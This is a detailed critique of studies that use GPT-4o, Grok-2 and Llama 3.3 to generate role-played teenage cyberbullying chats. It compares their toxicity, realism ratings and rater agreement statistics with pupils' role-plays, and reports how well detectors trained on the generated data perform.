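One weakness of the average error is that it can be much larger for a model that is too toxic than for one that isn't toxic enough, because toxicity can't fall below zero. A model that wrote no toxic text would have an error of only 0.186. GPT-4o's error of 0.155 is smaller than Grok's, but it means that GPT-4o's scores average about 0.03, a sixth of the pupils', so GPT-4o is proportionally much further from the pupils than Grok is. Llama's error is 0.060.

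The later paper also misreads its divergences for swearing. It describes GPT-4o as closest to the pupils, with a divergence of 0.0277, but gives a lower figure, 0.0068, for Grok. Cramér's V, reported in the same passage, also indicates a closer match for Grok. Grok comes closest in how swearing is divided among the roles, even though its characters swear far more. GPT-4o hardly swears, so its division among roles is based on very few words.

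### What the characters do

The table combines the main results from both papers. The upper rows give amounts, and the lower rows compare each model with the pupils.

| Measure | Pupils | GPT-4o | Grok-2 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic messages | 19.2% | 1.95% | 39.8% | 15.4% |
| Messages by bullies | 28.7% | 18.2% | 27.8% | 26.2% |
| Victim supporters' messages that defend or apologise | 24.7% | 71.0% | 99.1% | 80.7% |
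| Bullies' messages with humour | 13.3% | 10.7% | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| Divergence: messages by role | – | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Divergence: defence and apology by role | – | 0.082 | 0.062 | 0.025 |
| Divergence: humour by role | – | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.043 |
| Divergence: types of bullying | – | 0.032 | 0.074 | 0.080 |
| Divergence: toxicity over time | – | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Correlation: toxicity over time | – | 0.55 | −0.33 | 0.49 |

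The models match the pupils best on how much each role writes. Some of this agreement could come from the prompt, which fixes the number of characters in each role. If all eleven characters wrote equally often, the divergence from the pupils would be about 0.017. GPT-4o's divergence of 0.014 is only slightly lower. Grok's and Llama's are much lower, so some of their characters must have written more than others, in roughly the same pattern as the pupils.

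Kazemi and colleagues interpret the bullies' writing more messages than the victim as a sign of power, but each conversation has two bullies and one victim. In the role-play, a bully wrote about 14% of the messages on average, slightly less than the victim's 16%. In GPT-4o's conversations, a single victim supporter wrote 11% of the messages, more than a single bully's 9%.

The later paper also uses a more direct measure of power, the rate of commands and accusations, which a GPT model identified. The pupils' bullies used them in 9.1% of their messages and the victims in 4.8%, and bullies also used them more than victims in all three generated sets. But the pupils' victim supporters used them most, in 19.8% of their messages, while in GPT-4o's conversations the bully supporters had the highest rate. A victim supporter who writes "Leave him alone" is giving a command, and "You're being cruel"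 is an accusation, so the measure probably detects confrontation rather than power.

Defensive language shows a larger difference. About a quarter of the victim supporters' messages in the role-play defended someone or apologised, compared with 99% of the 1,277 in Grok's conversations. The pupils in this role also insulted the bullies, joked and changed the subject, and their mean toxicity of 0.178 was not far below the bully supporters' 0.243. Grok's conversations would therefore give a detector few training examples of victim supporters doing anything other than defending or apologising.

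Llama has the lowest divergence for defensive language, but its victim supporters used it more than three times as often as the pupils did. The divergence measures only each role's share of the defensive messages, not how common they are, and Llama's shares were roughly right. The divergence for toxicity has the same limitation.

The three models' victim supporters almost never joked. The classifier found humour in about four of their 4,374 messages, compared with about 34 of 628 (5.4%) in the teenagers' role-play. The bullies joked less too, especially in Grok's conversations, where humour fell from 13.3% of their messages to 3.1%. Real bullying is often presented as a joke that the victim is supposed to accept, so Grok may have replaced mockery with plain abuse. A GPT model did this labelling as well, and it may miss teenagers' jokes or detect its own more easily.

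The generated victims also used "you" and related words less than the pupils did. These words made up 5.7% to 7.5% of the pupils' words, depending on the role, but 3.3% of the generated victims' words for Llama, 2.5% for GPT-4o and 1.5% for Grok. The generated victims used "I" and related words more than the pupils who played victims. They seem to describe their feelings more and answer their attackers less. Translation may contribute to the difference, because Italian usually leaves out subject pronouns and the translators had to add them.

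### Types of bullying and vocabulary

General insults are the most common type of bullying in all four sets, and make up 42% of it in the pupils' role-play. GPT-4o's mix of types is closest to the pupils'. Grok and Llama wrote too many sexist insults and attacks on relatives, and Grok was the only model with a noticeable amount of racism. The mix of scenarios is unlikely to explain the excess of sexist insults, because ballet, the scenario most likely to attract them, makes up a smaller share of the models' conversations than of the pupils'.

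GPT-4o's good result on types is compatible with its low toxicity because the distribution of types covers only messages that GPT-4o itself had labelled harmful and ignores their severity. "You should probably sit somewhere else" and a foul-mouthed order to get out can both count as exclusion. The labels for some types, particularly defamation, are also unreliable.

Grok must have repeated words much more than the pupils did. It used 2,844 different words and they used 2,665, but Grok wrote about 3.6 times as much text, and a longer text normally contains many more different words. Comparing the two counts directly is therefore misleading, though Kazemi and colleagues treat them as a point of similarity.

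Kazemi and colleagues also used MTLD, a measure of word variety designed not to depend on text length. It is the average number of words before repetition reaches a set level. The pupils scored 56, Grok and Llama 52, and GPT-4o 76. These scores reflect variety within short stretches, so they can miss a phrase that returns in every conversation. GPT-4o's high score may even be a fault, since people in a heated group chat repeat themselves.

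### How toxicity changes during a conversation

To compare conversations of different lengths, Kazemi and colleagues divided each one into 20 equal bins. In a conversation of 100 messages, the first bin holds messages 1 to 5 and the last holds messages 96 to 100. They then averaged the toxicity scores in each bin across all the conversations in a dataset, which gave one curve of 20 points for the pupils and one for each model.

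The pupils' toxicity curve starts between 0.23 and 0.26, goes up and down, reaches 0.26 again near the middle and ends at 0.13. Llama's curve is closest to it in height and has almost the same overall slope. GPT-4o's curve follows the pupils' ups and downs slightly better than Llama's, with a correlation of 0.55, but lies far below the pupils' curve. Grok's curve lies far above it and has a correlation of −0.33, so its toxicity tended to be higher where the pupils' was lower. Yet Grok's divergence is only 0.007, about a third of GPT-4o's.

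Grok can have both a low divergence and a negative correlation because correlation compares the direction of the changes and ignores their size, while divergence compares each bin's share of the total. If toxicity changes only moderately, every bin has a share near 5%, so the divergence is low even if the trends are opposite. In a hypothetical example, one dataset's toxicity falls steadily from 0.23 to 0.17 over the 20 bins, while another's rises steadily from 0.17 to 0.23. The correlation is −1, the worst possible, but the divergence is only about 0.004. A model whose toxicity never changed would probably also score below 0.01 against the pupils.

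The published slopes suggest that Grok's toxicity rose gently over the conversation, while the pupils' fell. GPT-4o's toxicity is so low that its curve must be nearly flat, and its slope differs from the pupils' by 0.0028 per bin, so the pupils' toxicity fell by roughly 0.003 per bin. Grok's slope differs from theirs by 0.006, so its toxicity probably rose by about 0.003 per bin, or 0.06 over the whole conversation, which is small compared with its average of around 0.4.

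Even the direction of Grok's correlation is uncertain. With 20 independent points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.44 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level, and Grok's is weaker than that. Neighbouring bins also share speakers and topics, so they are not fully independent. The evidence supports only the conclusion that Grok did not reproduce the pupils' pattern, not Kazemi and colleagues' claim that its toxicity follows "an opposite direction".

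The pupils' curve is imprecise. Each bin contains about 110 of their messages, so its average could easily be wrong by up to 0.07. The lower toxicity at the end is probably real for these ten conversations, but the peak near the middle could be chance. An average curve may also not resemble any single conversation. If toxicity peaks early in half the conversations and late in the other half, the average will look fairly steady.

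### Does safety training explain the softening?

Kazemi and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's mild conversations to safety training. Differences in safety training could plausibly explain why the three models wrote so differently from the same prompt, but OpenAI, Meta and xAI also used different data and methods in the rest of their training.

A better test compares a base model, trained only to predict text, with a version of the same model that was also trained to follow instructions. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) made this comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. When the prompt was offensive, the base models often gave toxic replies, and in some cases the probability of a toxic reply exceeded 98%. The instruction-tuned versions were much less toxic, in some cases by more than 30%. This is good evidence that later training can make a model's writing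 less toxic, but it doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because instruction tuning also teaches a model to be helpful and polite.

*ToxiGAN* (2026), which describes a system for generating toxic training text, also reports that GPT-4 and Llama 3 tended not to write openly toxic material, even with prompts designed to elicit it. It suggests safety training as a possible reason but does not test this.

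The most detailed evidence on hostile characters comes from Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*. They asked 18 model configurations to play 800 characters from fiction, with 200 at each of four moral levels. Each model received a description of the character and the scene. Another language model then looked for places where the performance didn't fit the character and rated each one from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

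*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*,

where *D* is the sum of these ratings, *D*ₘ is the highest single rating and *T* is the number of times the character spoke.

| Type of character | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Scores fall by 0.59 from paragons to villains, slightly more than the deduction for one extra minor fault. Most of the drop comes between flawed but good characters and egoists, who are selfish but don't set out to hurt anyone. If models were failing mainly because they avoid harm, we would expect a larger drop between egoists and villains. Yi and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful and honest makes it hard for them to portray selfishness and deceit.

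Models often turned calculated manipulation into crude aggression. In one scene, Claude Opus 4.1 had two scheming rulers trade insults and physical threats when they should have tested each other with charm and veiled threats. This resembles Grok's bullies, who swear a lot and rarely joke, and is nearly the opposite of GPT-4o's, who hardly swear. Poor portrayal of villains can therefore make a conversation either too mild or too crude, and a toxicity score alone is not enough to judge whether a bully is convincing.

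Some of the results don't fit a simple explanation based on safety. The version of GPT-4o in the benchmark scored 2.65 on villains, above Grok 4's 2.54, although Grok-2 wrote much more aggressively than GPT-4o in *SynBullying*. Grok 4 is a later model, so it may behave differently. Villains described as loyal also lost more points than villains described as cruel. However, Yi and colleagues found that average penalties were slightly higher for negative traits (3.41) than for positive ones (3.16).

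Removing refusals doesn't make generated insults as varied as people's. In *So let's replace this phrase with insult...*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) used versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 that had been altered so they no longer refused to rewrite neutral sentences as toxic ones. The human-written set contained 390 different insults, while the generated sets contained between 293 and 386. The difference in repetition was larger. One Qwen3 model used the same swear word more than 15,000 times, while the most common one in the human set appeared about 6,000 times. Safety training may explain why a model avoids swearing, but it is a poor explanation for this repetition in models that swear freely.

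### The prompt, the models' style and the benchmark

The prompt explains Grok's exaggeration better than it explains GPT-4o's restraint. It asked for strong language, whereas the pupils decided for themselves how much to swear, and Grok may have followed this request more fully than the other two models. Running the prompt without the request would show how much of Grok's profanity depends on it.

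*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the information in a prompt can strongly affect toxicity. Six models imitated 1,186 real users of X who discussed the 2024 US election. When the prompt gave only a user's political leaning, the models wrote few toxic replies, while about 5% of the users' own replies were toxic. When the prompt also included the user's profile and 30 earlier posts, toxicity rose, and Google's models exceeded the human rate. These replies also tended to be more toxic than most of the user's posts in the prompt.

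Nudo and colleagues call this generative exaggeration, meaning that a model overdoes a person's most noticeable traits. One model used a rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as the people it imitated. A label such as "victim supporter", which names a single function, may have the same effect. Grok's victim supporters performed that function in 99% of their messages.

Writing a whole conversation in one reply may also make characters too orderly. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026), Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues asked newer models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, to continue 300 real meetings and debates for 30 turns. They checked for ten kinds of friction, such as interruptions, misunderstandings and evasive answers, and had another model rate how collaborative each conversation was from 1 to 10. The table gives the average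 ratings for GPT-4.1.

| How the conversation was written | Collaborativeness |
|---|---|
| By people | 5.7 |
| Ordinary prompt, 30 turns per request | 9.7 |
| Ordinary prompt, one turn per request | 8.6 |
| Prompt listing the kinds of friction, 30 turns per request | 9.4 |
| Prompt listing the kinds of friction, one turn per request | 1.3 |

The detailed prompt asked for friction only as often as it had occurred earlier in the meeting. The instruction had almost no effect when GPT-4.1 wrote all 30 turns at once, and the model produced far too much friction when it wrote one turn at a time. Neither method produced a normal meeting. Training GPT-4.1 on real conversations brought the overall ratings close to the human ones, but the model then repeated itself too much.

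These meetings contain little that safety training would discourage, but models still made them too smooth, so part of the problem seems to be a general tendency towards tidy, cooperative dialogue. The *SynBullying* models wrote about 100 messages per reply, and the same tendency could explain why their victim supporters stay on task and hardly ever joke. However, Kamoi and colleagues did not study hostile group chats, and a prompt that assigns two opposing sides may make excessive agreement less likely.

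*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) also found a difference in style that better descriptions of people did not remove. The researchers had nine open models imitate users of X, Bluesky and Reddit, and trained a classifier to tell the replies from real ones. When the models were given a description of each user, the classifier was still right at least 85% of the time. Toxicity, measured with the same tool Kazemi and colleagues used, was among the most useful clues for detecting replies from nearly all the models. Base models were generally harder to detect than instruction-tuned ones, but a much larger Llama model was no more convincing than the small ones.

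Adding the description made little difference, and sometimes made the replies easier to detect. Adding ten of the user's real replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about two to six percentage points, and adding related earlier posts lowered it further. The *SynBullying* prompt describes roles but gives no examples of how pupils write. Including a few messages from the role-play might bring the style closer, although Nudo and colleagues' results suggest that a model could exaggerate their most striking features. Researchers would also have to exclude those messages from the comparison.

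Comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions could separate some of these causes. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) does this with seven pairs of models, having both versions continue the same dialogues. A study of bullying could have both continue the opening of a role-played quarrel. If only the tuned version became milder, its later training would be the cause, but if both versions lost the jokes and changes of subject, the cause would be something else.

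Some of the apparent faults may also come from the authentic dataset being so small. Suppose the share of toxic messages typically varies by 8 percentage points between conversations. The average over ten conversations would then have a margin of error of nearly 6 points, more than the 4-point difference between Llama and the pupils. For the margin of error to reach GPT-4o's 17-point difference, the conversations would have to vary by about 24 points, which is much less likely when the average is 19%.

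More conversations of the same kind would make the averages more precise but wouldn't show how realistic the pupils' acting was. If the pupils held back, real bullying could be closer to Grok's level than the role-play suggests, and if they exaggerated, Llama's conversations might already be too harsh. The benchmark therefore determines which model looks most realistic, but it can't explain why the models differ so much.

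## How realistic human judges find the conversations

To test whether readers would believe that teenagers wrote the conversations, which counts of toxic messages can't measure, Kazemi and colleagues asked one senior social scientist and two senior computer scientists to rate samples. The raters, who didn't know who had written each conversation, found Llama 3.3's about as realistic as the pupils' role-play. BullyBench's raters read other conversations by the same model and found them much less realistic.

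### Ratings of 20-message excerpts

The evaluation used nine of the ten role-played conversations (the tenth was too short) and 24 generated ones, two per scenario from each model. Kazemi and colleagues took one 20-message snippet from each of the early, middle and late stages of every conversation, for a total of 99 snippets.

The raters could see the scenario and each writer's role. They first decided whether a snippet contained cyberbullying under the usual three-part definition. They then rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that the snippet was relevant to the scenario, that the characters behaved realistically for their roles, and that the exchange was plausible between teenagers. In the table, "bullying recognised" is the share of snippets in which most raters recognised bullying, and the last three rows are average ratings.

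| | Pupils | GPT-4o | Grok-2 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets | 27 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Bullying recognised | 100% | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Relevance to scenario | 4.73 | 4.57 | 4.94 | 4.74 |
| Role plausibility | 4.51 | 3.94 | 4.71 | 4.40 |
| Social realism | 4.38 | 4.11 | 4.04 | 4.36 |

Grok scored higher than the pupils on relevance and role plausibility. The gaps are small enough to be chance, but the questions may also have led raters to score stereotypical characters higher. Almost all the messages from Grok's victim supporters supported the victim, which a rater who saw the label "victim supporter" could easily find plausible. The pupils in this role also joked and changed the subject, which may have looked less relevant and less typical.

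### How often GPT-4o wrote recognisable bullying

Most raters recognised bullying in 16 of the 24 GPT-4o snippets, or 66.7%. Kazemi and colleagues write that about a third of GPT-4o's conversations contain no identifiable cyberbullying, but the percentage must refer to snippets, because the raters saw only eight GPT-4o conversations and two-thirds of eight is not a whole number.

The other eight snippets could have come from eight different conversations, in which case every conversation contained bullying. Even if they came from just three, only two conversations would have lacked recognised bullying in all three of their snippets. Those two may still have contained bullying that nobody rated, because three snippets make 60 messages, about half of an average GPT-4o conversation.

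GPT-4o's result is still notable because the raters recognised bullying in every snippet from the pupils, including the early ones. If the snippets were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in 800. If GPT-4o's eight failures came from only three conversations, then three of its eight conversations failed, compared with none of the pupils' nine, and a difference like that could arise by chance about one time in 12. A breakdown by conversation and stage would show which estimate is closer to the truth.

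The role labels probably made raters more willing to recognise bullying. Twenty messages offer little evidence of repetition, but a rater who knows that two of the writers are bullies may assume the aggression is part of a pattern. The perfect scores for the pupils, Grok and Llama are therefore less impressive than they look. GPT-4o's text must have been very mild for raters to reject a third of its snippets despite the labels.

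### Why the agreement scores differ so much

For social realism, the raters' agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of −0.030, which suggests no agreement beyond chance, but a prevalence-adjusted kappa of 0.861, which suggests very strong agreement. Both can be correct because the two measures define chance differently.

An example from BullyBench shows how. Five raters judged how relevant eight youth-written conversations were to their scenarios. Of the 40 ratings, 39 were 5 and one was 4. If we compare every pair of raters on every conversation, they agreed 95% of the time. But with so many fives, raters who chose at random in the same proportions would agree slightly more often, 95.125% of the time. Fleiss' kappa is therefore

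(0.95 − 0.95125) / (1 − 0.95125) = −0.026.

The adjusted measure does not depend on how common each rating was. Chance agreement is set at one half here, which gives (0.95 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.90. The adjusted figure is more sensible in this case because the raters agreed about nearly everything.

The realism ratings are harder to interpret because they were less uniform. Suppose that each rater had tossed a coin for every snippet and written down 4 or 5. They would agree half the time, exactly as expected by chance, so Fleiss' kappa would be about zero. But a measure for ordered scales can also give partial credit for near misses. With the quadratic weights that MedCalc's *Inter-Rater Agreement (Kappa)* describes, a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 − 1²/4², or about 0.94 of an agreement. The coin-tossers' average credit would be 0.969. Raters who used all five points equally often would average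 0.75 by chance, so the adjusted kappa would be

(0.969 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.875.

Raters who paid no attention to the snippets could therefore score slightly higher than the published 0.861, though other weights would give them a lower score. *Virtual audits of the urban streetscape*, a study of how consistently people rate streets from images, warns against treating the adjusted measure as if it measured the same agreement as kappa, and recommends reporting both. Kazemi and colleagues do report both, but they rely on the adjusted one when they conclude that the agreement supports the validity of their evaluation. The adjusted measure shows that the raters' scores were seldom far apart, but not that they agreed on which snippets were more realistic.

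The differences in average realism are also small. Even if we treat all the snippets as independent, the margin of error for the difference between two averages is about 0.3. Only the gap between Grok and the pupils, 0.34, is larger. Llama's average is close to the pupils' average, so its conversations could be somewhat more or less realistic than theirs.

Most of the ratings were 4 or 5, although the reported spread implies that some were lower. If an acceptable imitation already earns a 4, an excellent one can score only slightly higher. Researchers could test the scale by adding deliberately poor conversations, such as ones with the messages in random order. If these also averaged about 4, high ratings would be too easy to get.

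### Lower ratings for Llama in BullyBench

Verma and colleagues asked raters to read whole conversations, typically 50 to 75 messages long, and judge how far each was "a real exchange that could actually happen on social media". They describe the raters as two academics, two moderators and a 19-year-old in one place, and as four academics, one moderator and the 19-year-old in another.

Their appendix doesn't give average realism scores. It lists, for each possible rating, a number of agreements and disagreements, and these are easy to mistake for numbers of ratings. They appear to count pairs of raters, with each disagreeing pair entered twice, once under each rater's choice. If we halve the disagreements and add the agreements, we get 24 pairs for the Llama conversations on all nine questions. Three raters form three pairs per conversation, so 24 pairs correspond to eight conversations.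 On this reading, we can recover the individual ratings:

| Conversations | Ratings | Somewhat or very realistic | Very realistic | Mean (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 21 | 100% | 71% | 4.7 |
| Youth-written | 24 | 88% | 63% | 4.5 |
| Translated role-play | 12 | 75% | 17% | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 24 | 54% | 8% | 3.0 |

Six of the 24 ratings for Llama were "not realistic", the lowest available. The number of agreeing pairs implies that these six were spread over four of the eight conversations and came from at least two raters.

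These shares are approximate, because other tables in the same appendix imply five raters per conversation and more favourable ratings for the youth-written set. In those tables, raters also disagreed sharply about Llama. Three gave one of its conversations the lowest rating, while two rated it "somewhat realistic".

### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the difference may come from what each study compared Llama with. In BullyBench, the translated role-play, mostly from the French corpus, scored well below the Instagram exchanges. Kazemi and colleagues also used translated role-play as their standard, so Llama may have matched conversations that were only moderately realistic. The choice of comparison could explain why Llama's own scores were so different only if raters judge each conversation partly against the others they have read, since a generated conversation may look worse after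 real Instagram threads.

The prompts are another likely cause. Only BullyBench's prompt required steady escalation, which might look plausible for 20 messages but absurd over the whole conversation. Length could also matter because someone who reads the whole text can notice that characters repeat themselves or that everyone reconciles on cue.

The raters also had different backgrounds and instructions. Moderators see real abuse at work and may be harder to convince than researchers, but the published tables don't separate the groups. Verma and colleagues told raters that informal language could justify a higher realism score, which would favour teenagers' slang and emojis. They don't mention hiding the source of the conversations from raters. They also recruited the 19-year-old from the people who had annotated the youth-written messages, so this rater may have recognised some of them.

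The existing ratings are not enough to separate these explanations. Having the same raters judge the Llama conversations from both projects, some as snippets and some whole, would show how much the ratings depend on the prompt and how much on the length. Until then, Llama's rating of 4.36 is weak evidence that its conversations are as realistic as teenagers' own.

### A test with teenagers as judges

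A better method is to show judges two conversations side by side and ask which one people wrote. *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) used this method with Reddit discussions on everyday topics such as food and sport. The researchers replaced every comment in a real thread with a generated one of about the same length, and kept the usernames and the order of replies. The 203 participants in the analysis picked the human version 61% of the time overall, 66% of the time against GPT-4o, and 56% against Llama 3 70B, an earlier model than the one in *SynBullying*.

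Guessing would give 50%, so 61% is what we would expect if people knew the answer for 22% of the pairs and guessed the rest. A forced choice makes judges pick even when both conversations seem plausible, so it can reveal a difference between two conversations that would both have been rated 4 on a five-point scale. Bouleimen and colleagues found no clear overall effect of length, but their longest threads had 16 comments, so a 100-message quarrel might still be easier to identify.

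For cyberbullying, the judges should include teenagers, who may notice outdated slang or a reply that nobody their age would send. They would judge pairs of whole conversations about the same incident, with invented names instead of role labels. Researchers could have adults judge the same pairs to see whether age or experience changes the result.

If teenagers compare human conversations translated from Italian with generated ones in fluent English, they may learn to spot the translation, so both conversations should be shown in their original language. Length could also reveal which conversation is human, because the pupils' conversations are much longer on average than the generated ones. Researchers could ask the model to match the length of each human conversation. They could also match the length of individual messages in half of the pairs, which would show how much the judges rely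 on message length.

About 200 independent judgements would give an 80% chance of detecting a success rate of 60%. Those judgements should cover many conversations, since hundreds of teenagers judging the same ten role-plays would mostly show how realistic those ten are. The test should also include current models, because the published ratings apply only to models from early 2025.

The judges would also need to say whether anyone is being bullied and, if so, who, because a friendly chat by GPT-4o might pass as human and still be useless as an example of bullying. Without role labels, they would have to identify the victim from the messages, as a moderator does.

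Such a test would expose minors to abusive text. The safeguards that Verma and colleagues used with their young co-researchers would be a reasonable minimum: parental consent, the right to skip any task, and a psychologist on call. An ethics committee might also ask the researchers to remove the harshest conversations. The researchers would then need to apply the same limit to the human and generated sets and report how many conversations they removed from each, because a model will seem more realistic than it is if the judges never see its worst exaggerations.

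## Whether detectors trained on generated conversations work

Conversations that readers find unrealistic could still be used to train a detector to separate harmful messages from harmless ones. In two papers, Kazemi and colleagues trained detectors on generated conversations and tested them on the pupils' role-play. They adapted BERT, an older language model with 110 million parameters, to classify one message at a time as harmful or harmless. BERT is far less capable than GPT-4o but small enough to run on a child's phone.

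### Training without any authentic messages

In *Synthetic vs. Gold*, Kazemi and colleagues tested detectors on 439 of the pupils' 2,192 messages, using human labels. They trained the detectors on either the other 1,753 messages or generated ones in the same mix of scenarios, and used part of each training set to choose the best version of the detector. The results below for generated conversations come from training sets twice as large as the authentic one. Each score is an average over at least 50 detectors that differ only in their random starting points.

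| Training data | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic messages | 81.5% | 77.0% |
| Llama conversations | 75.8% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o conversations | 70.4% | 45.2% |
| Grok conversations | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| None: always answer "harmless" | 69.7% | 41.1% |

Accuracy is the share of messages that a detector labels correctly. A detector trained on authentic conversations is 11.8 percentage points more accurate than a program that never flags a message. The advantage falls to 6.1 points when the training conversations are generated by Llama and to 0.7 when they are generated by GPT-4o. A detector trained on Grok's conversations is less accurate than the program that never flags a message.

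Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless messages, so a detector can't do well by ignoring the rarer class. Tossing a coin for each message would score about 48%. The detector trained on Llama's conversations scores much higher than that, while the one trained on GPT-4o's scores slightly lower. The detector trained on Grok's conversations ranks above the GPT-4o one because the two fail in opposite ways.

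We can estimate from the two scores that the authentic-trained detector found about 61% of the harmful messages, the Llama-trained one 40% and the GPT-4o-trained one only 4%, or about six out of 133. The Grok-trained detector seems to have flagged more than half of the harmless messages. These estimates are rough because the published scores are averages over many detectors, but they suggest that the gap between 81.5% and 75.8% is more serious than it looks.

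Generated messages were also much less useful for training than the same number of authentic ones. When Kazemi and colleagues trained detectors on only a fifth of the authentic set, about 350 messages, accuracy was 73.7% and macro-F1 was 67.7%. Detectors trained on Llama's messages needed about 3,500 of them to do similarly well. Doubling the amount of generated text raised accuracy by 2.4 points for Llama but only 0.2 for GPT-4o, so more conversations from GPT-4o would probably not help.

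One reason may be that the generated conversations are too uniform. Detectors often scored above 90% on generated messages they had not trained on, but usually below 83% on the pupils' messages, which Kazemi and colleagues take as a sign that the generated text is less diverse. GPT-4o's conversations may also have given the detector too few harmful examples. In a test with the smaller GPT-4o set, repeating the harmful messages until they were as common as the harmless ones raised macro-F1 from 45.1% to 53.6%.

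The models' labelling, as well as their writing, may have affected these results, because each model apparently labelled its own conversations. Grok was the least accurate of the three at labelling the pupils' messages, so poor labels may explain part of its result. A fairer comparison would use one labeller for all the conversations, as *SynBullying* does.

### Machine labels on real messages

Researchers who have real messages but can't afford to label them can use a language model to do it. Kazemi and colleagues removed the human labels from the pupils' 1,753 training messages, had a language model relabel them, and trained BERT on the result. With Llama's labels, BERT reached 79.1% accuracy and 73.5% macro-F1. Its accuracy was 2.4 points lower than with the human labels, a difference of about ten of the 439 test messages, so the machine labels kept about 80% of the accuracy gain from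 training on authentic data.

Training on Llama's labels gave better results than training on GPT-4o's (77.9%), even though GPT-4o agreed with people more often. Overall agreement may therefore be a poor guide to which labels are best for training. The kinds of mistakes also matter, since a detector can learn a consistent mistake, whereas random mistakes may partly cancel out.

These results suggest that the main weakness of fully generated data is the text rather than the labels. Machine labelling saves annotation work, but researchers still need children's messages, and some human labels to check the detector.

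If cost and speed don't matter, a large model can do the detection itself. GPT-4o agreed with 83.1% of the human labels, slightly more than BERT did after training on such labels. Kazemi and colleagues still prefer BERT because checking every message with a large model would be expensive.

### Splitting by message or by conversation

A test is easier if the detector has already seen other messages from the same conversation. In an invented example, a class starts calling a boy "Swan" after he invites them to his ballet show. If researchers randomly split the messages between training and testing, both sets will contain "Swan" messages. The detector can learn that the nickname signals mockery in this conversation, which won't help it with any other class.

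*Synthetic vs. Gold* seems to split its data by message rather than by conversation. The training, validation and test sets all contain 30.3% harmful messages, and the test set holds about 20% of the messages from each of the four scenarios. Such even proportions would be very unlikely if the ten conversations, which differ greatly in length, had each been assigned whole to one set. The split favours detectors trained on authentic messages, because the generated conversations contain none of the pupils' nicknames or running jokes.

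In *SynBullying*, Kazemi and colleagues avoided the problem by training a detector on nine whole conversations, testing it on the tenth, and repeating this until every conversation had served as the test. They ran each experiment at least ten times. The main score is harm-F1, the F1 score for harmful messages only.

| Training data | Harm-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | 68.2% | 80.7% |
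| GPT-4o | 49.0% | 53.7% |
| Grok | 50.5% | 57.7% |
| Llama | 53.4% | 71.9% |
| Authentic and GPT-4o | 65.8% | 78.1% |
| Authentic and Grok | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Authentic and Llama | 68.7% | 81.2% |

The detector trained on authentic data did about as well as in the earlier test, where its scores imply a harm-F1 of roughly 67%. Learning the details of particular conversations may therefore not have helped it much. However, holding out one conversation also leaves more messages for training than the earlier split did, which could have made up for the harder test.

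Training on generated conversations alone again gave much worse results. The relevant baseline for harm-F1 is a program that flags every message. If a share *h* of the messages is harmful, the program's precision is *h* and its recall is 1, so its harm-F1 is 2*h* / (1 + *h*), or 46.5% when *h* is 30.3%. Training on the three generated sets gave scores only 2.5 to 6.9 points higher. If the test used GPT-4o's labels for the pupils' messages, as the paper's comparison of harmful shares does, the baseline would be 53.3% and none of the three sets would clearly beat it.

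The exact baseline also depends on how the researchers combined the ten tests. Suppose 10% of messages are harmful in half of the conversations and 50% in the other half. Flagging everything scores 18% on the first kind and 67% on the second, for an average of 42%. Applying the formula to the overall share of 30% gives 46% instead. Averaging by conversation would also give the shortest role-play, with fewer than ten messages, the same weight as one with hundreds.

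The detector trained on GPT-4o's conversations must have flagged far too many messages in this experiment, since its accuracy fell to 53.7%, whereas the earlier detector flagged almost none. The labelling method may explain the change. GPT-4o judged the *SynBullying* messages in context and labelled about a third of its own as harmful, although few are openly toxic. BERT processes one message at a time, so if it learns that a polite sentence can be harmful without the context that made it so, it may start flagging polite sentences in general.

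Neither way of splitting the data tests a detector on a new scenario. When one ballet conversation is left out, three others remain in the training set, and the generated conversations use the same four scenarios. A harder test would leave out all the conversations about ballet. Generated data might help most in that test, because a researcher can ask a model for conversations about situations that no role-play covers.

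### Does adding generated conversations help?

The best result in *SynBullying* comes from adding Llama's conversations to the authentic ones, which raised harm-F1 from 68.2% to 68.7%. Kazemi and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between runs for this experiment, so we can't judge whether the gain of 0.5 points could be chance.

In *Synthetic vs. Gold*, the macro-F1 of detectors trained on authentic data had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, which is a rough guide to how much scores vary. If the scores in *SynBullying* vary as much and each average covers ten runs, the margin of error for a difference between two averages is about 1.4 points. Averaging over ten conversations within each run could reduce the margin to about 0.4 points, and the gain would then be barely larger than the random variation.

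The choice of conversations adds further uncertainty that repeating the runs doesn't reduce. If the benefit of Llama's data typically varied by three points between conversations, the average over ten conversations would have a margin of error of about two points. Llama's gain is also the best result from three models. Adding Grok's conversations lowered harm-F1 by 0.5 points and adding GPT-4o's lowered it by 2.4, so the average effect of the three was negative.

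Generated conversations may still help where authentic data is scarcer. In *Synthetic vs. Gold*, using every authentic message twice raised accuracy by 0.2 points, and going from 80% to 100% of the authentic set raised it by 1.1. The detector therefore had little left to gain from more text of the same kind. It had much more room to improve with only 20% of the authentic set, but neither paper tests adding generated conversations to so small a set.

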